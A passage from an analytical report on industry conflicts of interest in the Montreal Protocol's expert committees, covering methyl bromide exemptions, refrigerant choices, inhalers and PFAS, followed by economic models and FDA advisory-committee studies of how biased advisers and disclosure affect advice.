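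The missing step was often a presumption about good practice. Suppose growers ask for 100 tonnes, and the committee presumes they could use 30 per cent less by covering the soil with a less permeable plastic film. It recommends 70 tonnes. If the report gives only the final figure, the growers won't know to object that the film is unsuitable for their fields. In 2004 the US asked the committee to disclose its presumptions about films, mixtures with chloropicrin, and treating whole fields or only strips, and to explain why it considered each practice feasible.

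Growers gave several examples of what outsiders could miss. California limited Telone, a substitute that may cause cancer, to 90,250 pounds a year in each township of 36 square miles. The state sometimes allowed more, but in 2004 strawberry growers in four townships reached even a doubled limit, so not every farmer who wanted to switch could. Carey said the committee repeatedly suggested raising forest seedlings in containers, which he calculated would add $120 million a year to the price of 1.2 billion seedlings. Botts said the committee assumed that farmers would adopt a new product as soon as a regulator approved it.

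The committee had reason to be sceptical of the growers' figures, however, because the American government had not accepted them itself. Users asked for about 15,000 tonnes for 2007, or 59 per cent of what the country had consumed in 1991. The government halved the request before sending it abroad. Susan Hazen of the EPA explained that some companies and their trade associations had asked for the same methyl bromide twice, and that other users no longer needed it or already qualified for a different exemption.

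The parties nevertheless accepted much of the American argument. UNEP's text of the Prague decision required the committee to state its standard presumptions, justify them and submit them to the parties for approval every year. The committee could not apply a presumption where a government had shown that local circumstances were different. If it treated two countries differently for the same use, it had to explain why. After an unfavourable recommendation, an applicant could send more evidence and have the committee reconsider.

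These rules made it easier to catch a slanted or careless recommendation, but they mostly helped applicants. The committee had to cite evidence and name comparable farms when it proposed a cut, but not when it approved a request in full. Governments that wanted an exemption gained the right to a second look, while environmental groups and makers of alternatives did not. The experts were unpaid and had hundreds of requests to assess, and approving a request now took less work than refusing it. The annual vote also gave applicant governments a say over the technical standards for their own requests.

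The outcome could have favored applicants more. A disputed paragraph in an earlier draft, which UNEP circulated in September 2004, would have let the committee recommend cuts for wasteful use only where a country was plainly making no effort or using outdated mixtures. The parties dropped the paragraph and confirmed that the burden of proof stayed with the applicant.

### Congress hears the growers

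The hearing took place in March 2005, four months after the Prague meeting. Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired it, said the process had so far been "neither credible or perhaps, not fair". Witnesses included officials from three agencies and representatives of farmers, millers, florists and strawberry growers. Nobody from the methyl bromide committee testified. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and Dow AgroSciences sent written statements.

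Several witnesses objected to secrecy. Bair said officials had thrown him out of treaty meetings where he only wanted to listen, and that no technical expert had ever called to ask about his figures or visit a mill. Castellano's industry had so far received no exemption for 2006 because the committee was "unable to assess" its request, though growers in Italy and Israel had received exemptions. Carey suspected that somebody chose the final number first and worked backwards.

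The witnesses asked for more openness towards applicants and less outside review. The strawberry commission wanted the committee to accept the EPA's figures without reducing them. Bair supported a bill that would have approved American requests without international review. Either change would have let the American government decide on its own request.

Lucas was also unhappy with the American government for asking for too little. He said a nomination was not a domestic regulatory action, and that the government had a responsibility to advocate for its citizens' needs. This put the EPA and Agriculture Department staff on the committee in a difficult position, because as members they could not take instructions, yet a congressional chairman was telling their employers to act as advocates.

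Dow's statement shows what the committee missed by having no member from a company that made alternatives to methyl bromide. According to Bair, Dow claimed that it could replace 40 per cent of fumigations in the milling industry that year. Bair replied that Dow had replaced about 8 per cent the year before, and that its product did not work in cold weather and was not approved for sugar, salt or spices. Dow and Bair both had a commercial reason to exaggerate, but together they identified the facts that an independent expert would need to check.

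### What happened to the exemptions

The table shows what the US asked for and received in the first three years. The approved amounts for 2005 and 2006 are approximate because McMurray and Gareau give them as percentages of 1991 consumption. Gareau gives only a minimum for 2007.

| Year | US request, tonnes | Approved, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,921 | about 9,500 |
| 2006 | 9,723 | just over 8,000 |
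| 2007 | 7,399 | more than 5,000 |

In 2007 Israel received exemptions for almost 1,000 tonnes of methyl bromide, and the European Union for close to 700. American strawberry growers kept receiving smaller exemptions until 2016. *Sociology in Global Environmental Governance?* reports that their use of methyl bromide ended that year.

The first exemption was large. Developed countries had to cut production and consumption of methyl bromide to 30 per cent of the 1991 level by 2003. For 2005, when the phase-out was supposed to be complete, the parties let the US use slightly more than 37 per cent of its 1991 level. They limited new production and imports to 30 per cent, so the rest had to come from stocks. David Doniger of the NRDC had complained in Nairobi that one country was trying to reverse its own phase-out.

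Later exemptions were smaller partly because the US asked for less, and they would have shrunk even if the committee had approved every request in full. A more informative measure, the share of each request that the parties approved, fell from over 90 per cent for 2005 to roughly 85 per cent for 2006, but one small drop cannot show whether the US and its growers were losing influence. The parties also set these amounts themselves and did not have to follow the committee.

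Some of the decline in the critical-use figures also came from moving methyl bromide into another category, although the gas still reached the atmosphere. Hazen told Congress that the government could make most of its reduction for strawberry nurseries because 90 per cent of their request qualified for the quarantine and pre-shipment exemption.

Existing stocks of methyl bromide are a stronger reason to think that the early exemptions were too generous. Decision IX/6 allowed new production only if stocks could not meet the need, but the committee had no information on stocks in the first round. Environmental groups later produced photographs and video of methyl bromide in American railway wagons and canisters, and estimated the total at 5,700 tonnes or more, a large part of a year's exemption. The American government treated the companies' figures as confidential business information, and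 said its farmers could not be sure of getting the gas because the owners could sell it abroad. A company could therefore withhold a decisive fact from the committee even if none of its employees were members.

Mayfield and Norman, whose study Gareau quotes, found that Californian strawberry growers' yields, acreage, exports and revenues all rose as their exemptions shrank, even though Mexican competitors could still use methyl bromide. The industry's worst forecasts were wrong, but they generally assumed a sudden ban, and growers got more than ten extra years. Economists who assumed a gradual withdrawal correctly predicted low costs. These results don't show how growers would have coped with the faster timetable the European Union wanted.

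The totals cannot show whether members with a stake in the exemptions influenced the advice. A better test would compare the committee's recommendations on American requests when American members took part with its recommendations when those members left the room or only answered questions. The co-chairs recorded what members did for each request on the disclosure forms, but did not share the forms.

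## Members whose employers sold the replacement products

A company with a new chemical to sell gains when governments ban the old one quickly, unlike the growers who relied on methyl bromide, who benefited when the committee was slow to accept a substitute. The company's engineer can give prompt and accurate help with the phase-out while encouraging people to see the employer's next product as the obvious choice. This influence is harder to notice than a delay because the phase-out still succeeds.

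Fluorochemical producers sold one family of refrigerants after another as the treaty's controls tightened. It is much less clear whether their employees on the technical committees had anything to do with that.

### Who sells which refrigerant

Refrigerators and air conditioners move heat by evaporating a fluid in one place and condensing it in another. HCFCs and then HFCs replaced CFCs as the fluid in many of these machines, and the treaty now restricts both replacements. The newest fluorinated fluids, hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), have a double bond between two carbon atoms that makes them break down quickly in the air. Most HFOs warm the climate no more than the same weight of carbon dioxide would.

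| Refrigerant | Harm to ozone | Harm to climate | Main drawback in use | Who earns money from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCFCs | Some | Mostly high | Treaty phase-out | Fluorochemical producers |
| HFCs | None | Mostly high | Treaty phase-down | Fluorochemical producers |
| HFOs | None | Very low | Many are mildly flammable; some leave a lasting acid | Fluorochemical producers |
| Ammonia | None | None | Toxic | Mainly builders of industrial plants |
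| Carbon dioxide | None | Very low | High pressure | Mainly equipment makers |
| Hydrocarbons | None | Very low | Highly flammable | Gas suppliers and appliance makers |

AGC, which employs committee co-chair Takeshi Eriguchi, makes all three families of fluorinated chemicals, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's list. Such a company can support ending HCFCs, and later cutting HFCs, without leaving the business.

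A producer can also patent a new HFO or blend. Ammonia, carbon dioxide and propane are ordinary industrial chemicals that many firms sell cheaply, so nobody earns much from selling them. People with a commercial reason to advocate them mostly work for companies that build the machines that use them.

### What the refrigeration committee expected

HFC-134a, the intended replacement for CFC-12 in household refrigerators, took only part of the market. By the end of 2004, manufacturers had converted more than 96 per cent of new production to refrigerants that do not deplete ozone. Of the converted production, 63 per cent used HFC-134a and 35 per cent used hydrocarbons, according to UNEP's *Report of the Refrigeration, Air Conditioning and Heat Pumps Technical Options Committee* (2007), the committee's assessment for 2006.

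In the mid-1990s, the Danish EPA saw Danish use of HFCs rise as CFCs disappeared, while other firms developed refrigeration systems that ran on hydrocarbons, ammonia or water. The early expectation was therefore too narrow, though not necessarily deliberately so, since hydrocarbon refrigerators reached the market later.

By 2006 the committee described the non-fluorinated options in every sector. The table shows who led some of its chapters.

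| Use | Chapter leaders' employers | Non-fluorinated options |
|---|---|---|
| Shops and supermarkets | École des Mines, Paris | Hydrocarbons and carbon dioxide growing, especially in Europe and Japan |
| Industrial refrigeration | Jäggi/Güntner; Star Refrigeration | Ammonia already common in developed countries |
| Air conditioners | Carrier | Hydrocarbons possible in small units; carbon dioxide many years behind |
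| Large water chillers | Johnson Controls | Limited use of ammonia and hydrocarbons |
| Cars | Delphi; Technical University of Braunschweig | Carbon dioxide the leading candidate since 1998 |

None of the people mentioned above worked for a fluorochemical producer. Jianjun Zhang of the Chinese fluorochemical company Zhejiang Lantian was a full member of the committee, but Donald Bivens of DuPont and Kent Anderson, president of the International Institute of Ammonia Refrigeration, were only consulting members.

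The air-conditioning chapter is the easiest to suspect of bias. Fred Keller of Carrier led it, and it concluded that HFC blends were the most likely near-term replacements for HCFC-22. Carrier sold air conditioners and had no obvious reason to want an early switch to propane, which is highly flammable and would have required redesigning them.

The forecast was accurate. Eleven years later, in *Building a Strong Foundation for Continued Success* (2017), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, still described the blend HFC-410A as widely used. It added that companies were increasingly promoting one of the blend's ingredients, HFC-32, as a refrigerant in its own right. But large manufacturers like Carrier helped make the forecast come true by deciding what to build. An engineer who knows the employer's plans can predict the market very well, and a government that trusts the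 prediction may see little reason to prepare for anything else.

A Carrier employee led the chapter. His job may have affected its conclusion, but this is an inference, and the danger of putting several kilograms of propane in a building is a good alternative explanation.

The industrial chapter shows why a member's affiliation is weak evidence against a finding. One of the chapter's leaders, Andrew Pearson, worked for Star Refrigeration, a Scottish company that builds ammonia refrigeration plants. The chapter reported that companies replacing CFCs and HCFCs in developed countries had invested mainly in ammonia plants. A critic who dismissed Keller's findings because of his employer would also have to dismiss Pearson's, even though ammonia really was common in large plants.

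Customers and governments also caused changes in the market that the committee only reported. Some beverage and ice-cream companies had promised in 2004 to stop using HFCs in their equipment, which created demand for cabinets that ran on hydrocarbons or carbon dioxide. Japan subsidised efficient water heaters that used carbon dioxide, and the committee expected sales of more than 300,000 in 2006.

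### The car refrigerant that nobody had published

The committee's account of car air conditioning is a good test, because a fluorochemical product later won most of that market. The European Union had decided to ban HFC-134a in new types of car from 2011 and in all new cars from 2017. Any replacement had to have a global warming potential of 150 or less, meaning that a kilogram of it would warm the climate no more than 150 kilograms of carbon dioxide would.

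Carmakers and suppliers had already shown some prototypes that ran on carbon dioxide and others that ran on HFC-152a, a mildly warming HFC. Then, in early 2006, several chemical companies announced new refrigerants. UNEP's 2006 assessment named the main ingredients of one, but the companies had not published the formulas of two others.

German carmakers, worried about the cost and safety of the earlier candidates, organised a joint study of the new ones. The committee reported these developments and predicted that at least two refrigerants would share the market, but did not recommend the chemical companies' products. The car industry later settled mainly on HFO-1234yf, which both Honeywell and DuPont sold.

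If producers' staff had steered the committee towards HFOs, its report would probably have been more favourable to the new chemicals. The episode also shows that having company members doesn't guarantee a committee the information it needs. Although DuPont had a consulting member, commercial secrecy kept the committee from learning enough about the new refrigerants to judge the products that would matter most. In its report, the committee expected the technological options for refrigeration and air conditioning to stay much the same for the next four years.

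Equipment around the world already held more than 1.5 million tonnes of HCFCs, about 60 per cent of all refrigerant in use, and owners would need to service that equipment even as HCFC supplies fell. The committee expected the quantity of HFCs in equipment to grow quickly for at least a decade, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down as well. EIA has warned developing countries against a "double transition", in which they pay to replace HCFCs with HFCs and then pay again to replace the HFCs.

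Later reports gave some alternatives more room. UNEP's *Report of the Refrigeration, Air Conditioning and Heat Pumps Technical Options Committee* (2023) has a chapter on "not-in-kind" technologies, which cool without the usual compressor cycle. In 2006 the committee covered them in short passages in its chapters on refrigerators and chillers. A separate chapter makes them easier for delegates to find, but we can't infer from it whether the committee had come to view them more favourably.

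The market for non-fluorinated refrigerants had grown by then. EIA's *Beyond Words* (2023), a review of companies' promises on HFCs, found that makers of refrigeration equipment had done particularly well and singled out their use of natural refrigerants. EIA campaigns for these refrigerants, so its praise for manufacturers is fairly good evidence that the change was real.

The committee's present leaders do not work for refrigerant producers, but one has indirect ties to them. The Ozone Secretariat lists three professors and one consultant, Natarajan Rajendran, as co-chairs. Two American industry groups reimburse Rajendran's travel: the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, which represents makers and users of fluorinated gases, and the Air Conditioning, Heating and Refrigeration Institute. Reimbursed travel is a small benefit, though it may matter if Rajendran could not otherwise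 attend.

### Industry authors on the 2005 special report

In 2005 TEAP and the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, published a special report on protecting the ozone layer without worsening climate change. Governments needed to know how far they could replace ozone-depleting substances without relying on HFCs. Producers had more at stake in this question than in the phase-out of CFCs, because they were still expanding their HFC business.

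IPCC's *Authors and Reviewers* (2005), an annex to the report, lists ten lead or coordinating lead authors from companies that made fluorinated chemicals. Three worked for Arkema, two each for DuPont and Honeywell, and one each for 3M, Daikin and Great Lakes Chemical. Nick Campbell of Arkema and Rajendra Shende of UNEP coordinated the chapter on future supply, demand and emissions of HFCs. Mack McFarland of DuPont was the only review editor for the chapter on how ozone and climate interact. Review editors check that authors deal properly with reviewers' comments.

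Campbell had a larger role than the CFC producers did in 1989, when they only supplied forecasts. A chapter on future supply needs figures from producers, who know their own capacity and sales, but a producer's employee doesn't have to lead it. Even so, it's not obvious which forecast would have suited Arkema. A high estimate of HFC demand might make the gases look indispensable, but it might also persuade governments to restrict them.

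People with other interests also took part. Daniel Colbourne of Calor Gas, a British supplier of hydrocarbons, was a lead author on refrigeration alongside Bivens of DuPont. Roland Hwang of the NRDC worked on car air conditioning, and Mahi Sideridou of Greenpeace was a review editor for the chapter on methods. Four of the refrigeration chapter's twelve authors were company employees, and only one of the four worked for a fluorochemical producer.

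The structure of that IPCC chapter also made it harder to leave an option out. For commercial, food and industrial refrigeration, the chapter described HFC and non-HFC technologies in separate sections and then compared them. An engineer who preferred HFCs would have had to argue for them against ammonia or carbon dioxide, in front of a colleague who sold hydrocarbons.

The annex classifies outside reviewers less helpfully. It lists DuPont, Honeywell, Solvay and many other companies under "Non-Governmental Organisations", the same heading as Greenpeace. A reader who saw only the total under that heading would greatly overestimate how many reviewers represented environmental groups.

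The list of names shows who wrote and edited the report, but not whether employees of Arkema or DuPont changed a conclusion or whether Greenpeace objected to their presence. Supporting either claim would require the drafts, the review comments or an account from someone who was there.

### Safety standards and the HFOs left off the list

Companies can also influence the choice of refrigerant through bodies outside the treaty. An international safety standard may limit how much flammable refrigerant a machine can hold. If the limit is too low for propane to cool a room, manufacturers cannot easily sell a propane air conditioner, even if it works well. TEAP can then accurately report that the option is difficult to use.

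EIA's 2017 briefing describes four working groups that were revising such standards. Each had 25 to 51 participants from developed countries but only one to three from Article 5 countries. The group revising the limits for mildly flammable refrigerants in air conditioners expected to finish in about a year. The group working on more flammable refrigerants, including hydrocarbons, expected to take two to six years.

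EIA believed the first subject had moved ahead because American, European and Japanese companies wanted to sell HFC-32, HFOs and new blends. This is plausible, though highly flammable gases also need more safety testing, which could explain part of the difference. EIA took its figures from a TEAP task force, so in this case the panel had helped outsiders see an imbalance.

Some panel members also help write standards. Mary Koban of Chemours declares work for four standards bodies on new refrigerants and their safe use. A member in this position, like Gary Taylor in his double role in fire protection, could help remove an obstacle or keep it in place, and then describe it in a report as a fixed feature of the market.

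Governments made another choice that suited HFO producers. When they agreed to phase down HFCs in 2016, they left two HFOs and another gas with a low warming potential, HFC-161, off the list of controlled substances. The United States, Canada and Mexico had included all three in their proposals from 2010 to 2012, then dropped them in 2013 without giving a reason. Island states kept HFOs in their proposals.

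EIA objected that countries would not have to report production or trade in these gases, and that smugglers could label controlled HFCs as HFOs. The low warming potential of the three gases is a reasonable ground for leaving them uncontrolled, though reporting them would have been a small burden on producers. Lobbying may have influenced the decision, but EIA offers no evidence of it and does not blame TEAP. The panel had drawn attention to the gases by identifying them as important ingredients in 36 of 40 HFC blends.

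### Inhalers and essential-use exemptions

Many people with asthma take their medicine from a metered-dose inhaler, a small pressurised can that releases a measured puff. CFCs were once the propellant. Drug companies could not simply switch to another gas, because it might change how much medicine reached the lungs, and regulators had to approve the new inhaler. After the CFC phase-out, governments could therefore ask for an essential-use exemption. The aerosols committee assessed each request, and the parties decided.

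An exemption required a medical need. As with methyl bromide, users also had to limit their use and emissions, and stocks had to be insufficient. The committee needed people who understood how inhalers were developed, and the drug companies employed many of them.

These experts could have opposite interests. A company that had spent heavily on an HFC inhaler would gain from an early end to CFC exemptions, because its cheaper competitors would have to leave the market or change their products, while a company that still sold CFC inhalers would gain from longer exemptions. A doctor with no shares in either company might also favour longer exemptions, because asthma patients can die without an inhaler.

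Drug company employees helped write the assessments. The chapter on medical aerosols in the 2005 special report had seven authors, three of whom worked for Oriel Therapeutics, Boehringer Ingelheim and AstraZeneca, according to the IPCC annex. Ashley Woodcock, who now co-chairs TEAP, coordinated the chapter with Paul Atkins of Oriel. We can't infer from their authorship how strictly the aerosols committee treated exemption requests.

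The disputed 2004 draft, which UNEP circulated to delegates, would have limited cuts to methyl bromide requests. It stated that neither the aerosols committee nor the parties had ever used the clause on use and emissions to cut a country's request. It added that the parties had never reduced a request because of stocks, though stocks had sometimes been as much as six times the amount a country asked for.

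If true, this suggests that the two safeguards had little practical effect. But the draft made the claim in support of an argument, without examples or a count of requests. The claim also covers only two grounds for reducing a request, and the committee could have had others, such as patients already having a good alternative. The draft is therefore a reason to suspect leniency, but it doesn't show how often the committee reduced requests or whether drug-company members argued against reductions.

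Generous stocks may also have been sensible, because a shortage of inhalers puts patients at risk, while a strawberry grower who runs short of fumigant loses money. The committee might have accepted such stocks even if none of its members had worked for a drug company.

HFC inhalers now face a similar change, because their propellants warm the climate. TEAP's 2024 report covers the difficulties of switching to propellants that warm it less. The companies that develop the new inhalers will again know the most about them and have the most to gain from a quick switch.

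### The dispute over persistent fluorinated chemicals

The latest argument concerns per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a large group of fluorinated chemicals. Many of them, or their breakdown products, last for a very long time in the environment. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines the group to include the refrigerants HFC-134a and HFO-1234yf but not HFC-32. The first two can form trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which dissolves in water and is very hard to remove.

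In January 2023, European authorities proposed restricting the manufacture, sale and use of PFAS throughout the EU. The proposal drew more than 5,600 comments between March and September that year, according to ATMOsphere (2026), which promotes natural refrigerants. The proposal uses the OECD definition of PFAS and covers TFA. One of its aims is to stop companies from replacing one harmful PFAS with another. It excludes the active ingredients of medicines, which do not include inhaler propellants.

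This matters to TEAP because a refrigerant can pass every test for ozone and climate and still pollute water. If the committees assessed HFOs only on ozone and climate, HFOs would look better than they would in a full comparison. Producers can answer that HFO-1234yf itself disappears from the air within weeks, and that ammonia and propane have dangers of their own. ATMOsphere has a commercial interest too, since restrictions on fluorinated gases would help the companies it works with.

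Fluorochemical producers also disagree with each other about which gases should stay in use. A rule based on the OECD definition would hurt sellers of HFO-1234yf but could help sellers of HFC-32. If a committee includes employees of both, each has a reason to correct the other, but neither has much reason to recommend propane.

The treaty's division of work offers some protection. The environmental effects panel, which has drawn mostly on academics, does most of the work on TFA's health and environmental effects. TEAP's committees deal with what PFAS rules would mean for users. For example, the fire committee's part of TEAP's 2024 report has a section on these rules. Yu Bohong, who declares patents on making HFCs, now sits on that committee.

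The patents give Yu a clear interest in how the committee describes PFAS restrictions and could justify a recusal, but they are not evidence that Yu changed the wording. Public evidence on this dispute is thin. Neither ATMOsphere's timeline of the EU proposal nor EIA's 2017 briefing identifies a passage that a producer's employee softened, so for now the suspicion is based on where the members work.

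## What studies of other expert bodies show about these safeguards

Ozone committees meet in private and agree on a single text, so outsiders cannot match a member's employer to a particular finding. Researchers have better evidence from other settings. The experts who advise the US government on new drugs vote on the record, and experimenters can run the same advice session with and without a declaration of interest. Economists have also worked out how much a reader can learn from an adviser whose bias is known. This research helps in judging three safeguards: balancing the interests on a committee, disclosing them, and excluding the people who have them.

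### How much a biased adviser can convey

Suppose governments want to know how soon industry can give up a chemical. They know only that the date falls within the next ten years, and they consider every date in that period equally likely. An engineer knows the actual date. Governments want to set the deadline on that date, but the engineer would like it a year later.

If governments believed the engineer, the engineer would add a year to the true date. Governments would expect this and subtract a year, so the engineer would add two, and so on, so no exact date is believable. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that such an adviser can still convey a range that contains the true answer, but nothing more precise.

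With a bias of one year, the engineer has only two believable messages, "less than three years" and "more than three years". Governments set the deadline at the middle of the range they are told, which is either one and a half years or six and a half. An engineer who knows that the true date is two years away wants a deadline of three years, which is closer to one and a half than to six and a half, so the engineer tells the truth. If the true date is exactly three years away, the engineer wants four, which is midway between the two deadlines, and has no reason to prefer either message. With any other dividing line, the engineer would gain by lying about some dates.

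If the ten years are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a bias b of one year equals 0.1. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, derives the general rule that each range must be 4b wider than the one before it. With N ranges, the extra widths add up to 2N(N − 1)b, which must be less than 1 to leave room for the first range. For b = 0.1, the total is 0.4 with two ranges and 1.2 with three, so the engineer can convey at most two. For b = 0.02, a bias of about ten weeks, the total is 0.8 with five ranges and 1.2 with six, so the limit is five.

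The table shows the most informative outcome for several biases. The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between the deadline governments set and the true date.

| Engineer's bias | Messages | Dividing lines, years | Typical error, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exact date | None needed | 0 |
| 0.2 years | 5 | 0.4, 1.6, 3.6 and 6.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 year | 2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 2.5 years or more | 1 | None | 2.9 |

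At a bias of two and a half years, a quarter of the whole scale, governments might as well not ask.

The engineer in this example is much less precise about late dates than early ones. With the ten-week bias, the first range covers less than five months and the last covers more than three and a half years. Governments can therefore trust a producer's engineer who admits that the old chemical could be phased out soon more than one who asks for many more years.

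Distrust also hurts the engineer. If governments could rely on the engineer to tell the exact truth, they would always set the deadline one year before the date the engineer wants. When the engineer has only two believable messages to choose from, the deadline typically misses that date by about two years. A company may therefore gain from rules that make its staff more credible, even if those rules stop them from slanting their answers.

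These results depend on strong assumptions. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that the adviser in this model can send any message without penalty, whatever the truth is, unlike an adviser who has to show evidence. The model also assumes that governments know the exact size of the adviser's bias and ask a single question once. Real engineers can bring test results, and they meet the same colleagues again for the next assessment. The test results probably matter most, because a committee that can see the failed compressor, or at least the measurements, needs to know much less about the engineer's motives.

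The source of the bias makes no difference in the model. An engineer who wants a later deadline because of a salary and one who wants it out of conviction both have to be vague. Under the ozone rules, only the first has a conflict of interest. That may be fair, but a reader of the report should allow for both kinds of bias.

A biased adviser can be more helpful on some questions than on others. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so the buyer can believe what the seller says about which is better. This advice raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the buyer gains too. A company that sells both HFC-32 and an HFO, and earns about as much from each, could likewise give believable advice about which one suits a particular air conditioner. The same company would be a poor guide to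 whether the owner should use propane instead.

### When a second expert helps

*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extended the analysis to a decision maker, such as a committee, that hears two interested experts in turn. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. Even then, one round does not reveal the whole truth, though a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other may.

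Counting affiliations is therefore a poor way to check a technical panel's balance. Two rival HFO makers both gain if supermarkets choose HFOs over carbon dioxide, so on that question an engineer from the second company adds little that governments can rely on. An engineer from a company that builds carbon dioxide systems would add much more. The right balance depends on the question, because the same two HFO makers are useful opponents when the panel compares their products.

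The methyl bromide dispute between Dow and the American millers had the structure that Krishna and Morgan recommend, but it took place before Congress rather than in the committee.

A second engineer with the same bias may still help a real committee, because the two may have run different tests. The finding that such an expert never helps also depends on how the experts report, even when they have no evidence that anyone can check. Wolitzky describes a case in which two experts report separately and the decision maker responds to any disagreement with a choice that both dislike. Neither then gains by lying alone, so both can tell the truth. Governments could hardly set an unreasonable deadline just to punish two engineers for disagreeing, but they could ask for separate written estimates before the committee meets, so that the second engineer couldn't adjust an answer to match the first.

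Consensus reports lose part of this benefit. Members may rebut one another at length in the meeting, but governments receive a single agreed text and do not see which claims survived an opponent's challenge. The ozone rules do require reports to reflect minority views. Krishna and Morgan's result suggests that these views are more informative when they come from someone with the opposite interest, and readers can tell that only if the report names the people who disagreed.

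### How drug advisers with company ties voted

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. Many of these experts also consult for drug companies or own shares in them. In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) reviewed the transcripts of 221 meetings that 16 committees held between 2001 and 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little about its advisers.

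At least one committee member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings. Committee members were recused from about 1 per cent of their appearances, and the transcripts included a reason for only 4 of the 22 recusals.

Lurie and colleagues analysed the votes at 76 meetings that had a yes-or-no question about a particular drug. The share of people at a meeting with conflicts of interest did not predict how the vote went. Within the same meeting, however, people with any conflict were 10 per cent more likely to favour the drug than people without one, and people with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker were 20 per cent more likely to favour it.

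The competitor result is odd, because one might expect a person with a stake in a rival company to vote against the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that people with any kind of company tie may also be friendlier to the industry. If so, the difference reflects what the ozone rules call bias more than a conflict of interest. They found no clear effect in either direction for ties to the drug's own maker, but they had only 11 meetings to study.

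They also recalculated the votes without anyone who had a conflict. The result became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and stayed the same at 4. No result changed from approval to rejection or the reverse.

The average can mislead. At a meeting in 2005, after the study period, the FDA asked its advisers about the risks of three painkillers. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for advisers without conflicts. Without the first group's votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

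A later study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), used 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011, enough to separate different kinds of tie. The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds that members with a given kind of tie voted for the drug's maker with the odds for members who had no ties. The last column shows what each ratio would mean on a question where members without ties split evenly.

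| Financial tie | Odds ratio | Votes for the maker, if others split 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| To the drug's maker only | 1.49 | 60% |
| To the maker and its competitors | 1.16, not statistically significant | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the maker only | 4.97 | 83% |

Ties to several companies thus appeared much less worrying than a tie to one. The Milbank Quarterly's own summary, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), also reports that members who took honoraria from both the maker and its competitors were less likely than members without ties to vote for the maker.

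Someone with many clients may not depend much on any of them. Companies may also choose advisory board members who already think well of the product, in which case the opinion came before the tie. The voting records are not enough to tell these explanations apart. The cause may matter less than the pattern to a co-chair deciding whom to ask to leave the room, because a member who sits on one company's advisory board is more likely to side with that company either way.

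The finding also may not fully apply to refrigerants, because a consultant who works for three fluorochemical companies may have no favourite among them but still has a reason to prefer fluorinated gases to ammonia. Ties to several companies offset each other only if the companies want different answers to the question.

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that the link between company ties and votes depended on how a conflict was measured. With the FDA's narrow measure, conflicts had a consistent but weak link to votes for approval. With a broader measure, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Characteristics of the experts, such as their level of expertise, predicted votes better than financial ties did. Experts with the most company work may also be the best informed, which may make them harder to persuade.

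None of these studies can show whose votes were right. A member with company ties who votes for a drug may be biased, or may know from experience that it works. The studies also don't show how company employees would vote, because industry representatives sit on these FDA committees but cannot vote. An engineer employed by Chemours or Carrier has a much stronger tie to one company than a professor with a consulting contract, so the effect on votes could well be larger.

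The FDA's committees also show how hard it is to identify people who can counterbalance industry. Each includes a patient representative and a consumer representative, who are meant to bring the public's view. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to conflicts of interest among these representatives than among its scientists, although drug companies help to fund some of the organisations they come from. Lurie and colleagues had found similar ties among members of the public who spoke at meetings. In at least 32 instances, groups that appeared to represent patients had received money from a company with a stake in the meeting, and sponsors paid to fly in 47 speakers.

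As in the ozone lists, a seat labelled "non-governmental organisation" does not guarantee an opposing interest. It is more useful to know who funds the organisation and what those funders would like the committee to conclude.

### What people do with a disclosed interest

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows the adviser's bias and corrects for it perfectly. Disclosure is meant to let real readers do the same, but a declaration names the adviser's employer without showing how biased the adviser is. Readers have to guess how far to discount the advice, and the adviser may also give different advice after making the declaration.

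*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment with jars of coins that tested both reactions. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the method. The researchers assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between 10 and 30 dollars. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from a metre away and read an adviser's suggestion before guessing its value. Estimators always earned more for an accurate guess.

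The advisers worked under three conditions. In the first, they also earned more if the estimator was accurate. In the second, they earned more if the estimator guessed high, and the estimator did not know this. In the third, they had the same incentive, but the estimator saw a note disclosing it in large bold type under the suggestion. The jars were worth 18.16 dollars on average.

| Advisers earned more for | Estimator told of a conflict | Average advice | Exaggeration above adviser's own estimate |
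|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | No conflict to disclose | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it, and may also feel freer to mislead somebody who has been warned. The two probably work together, but the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

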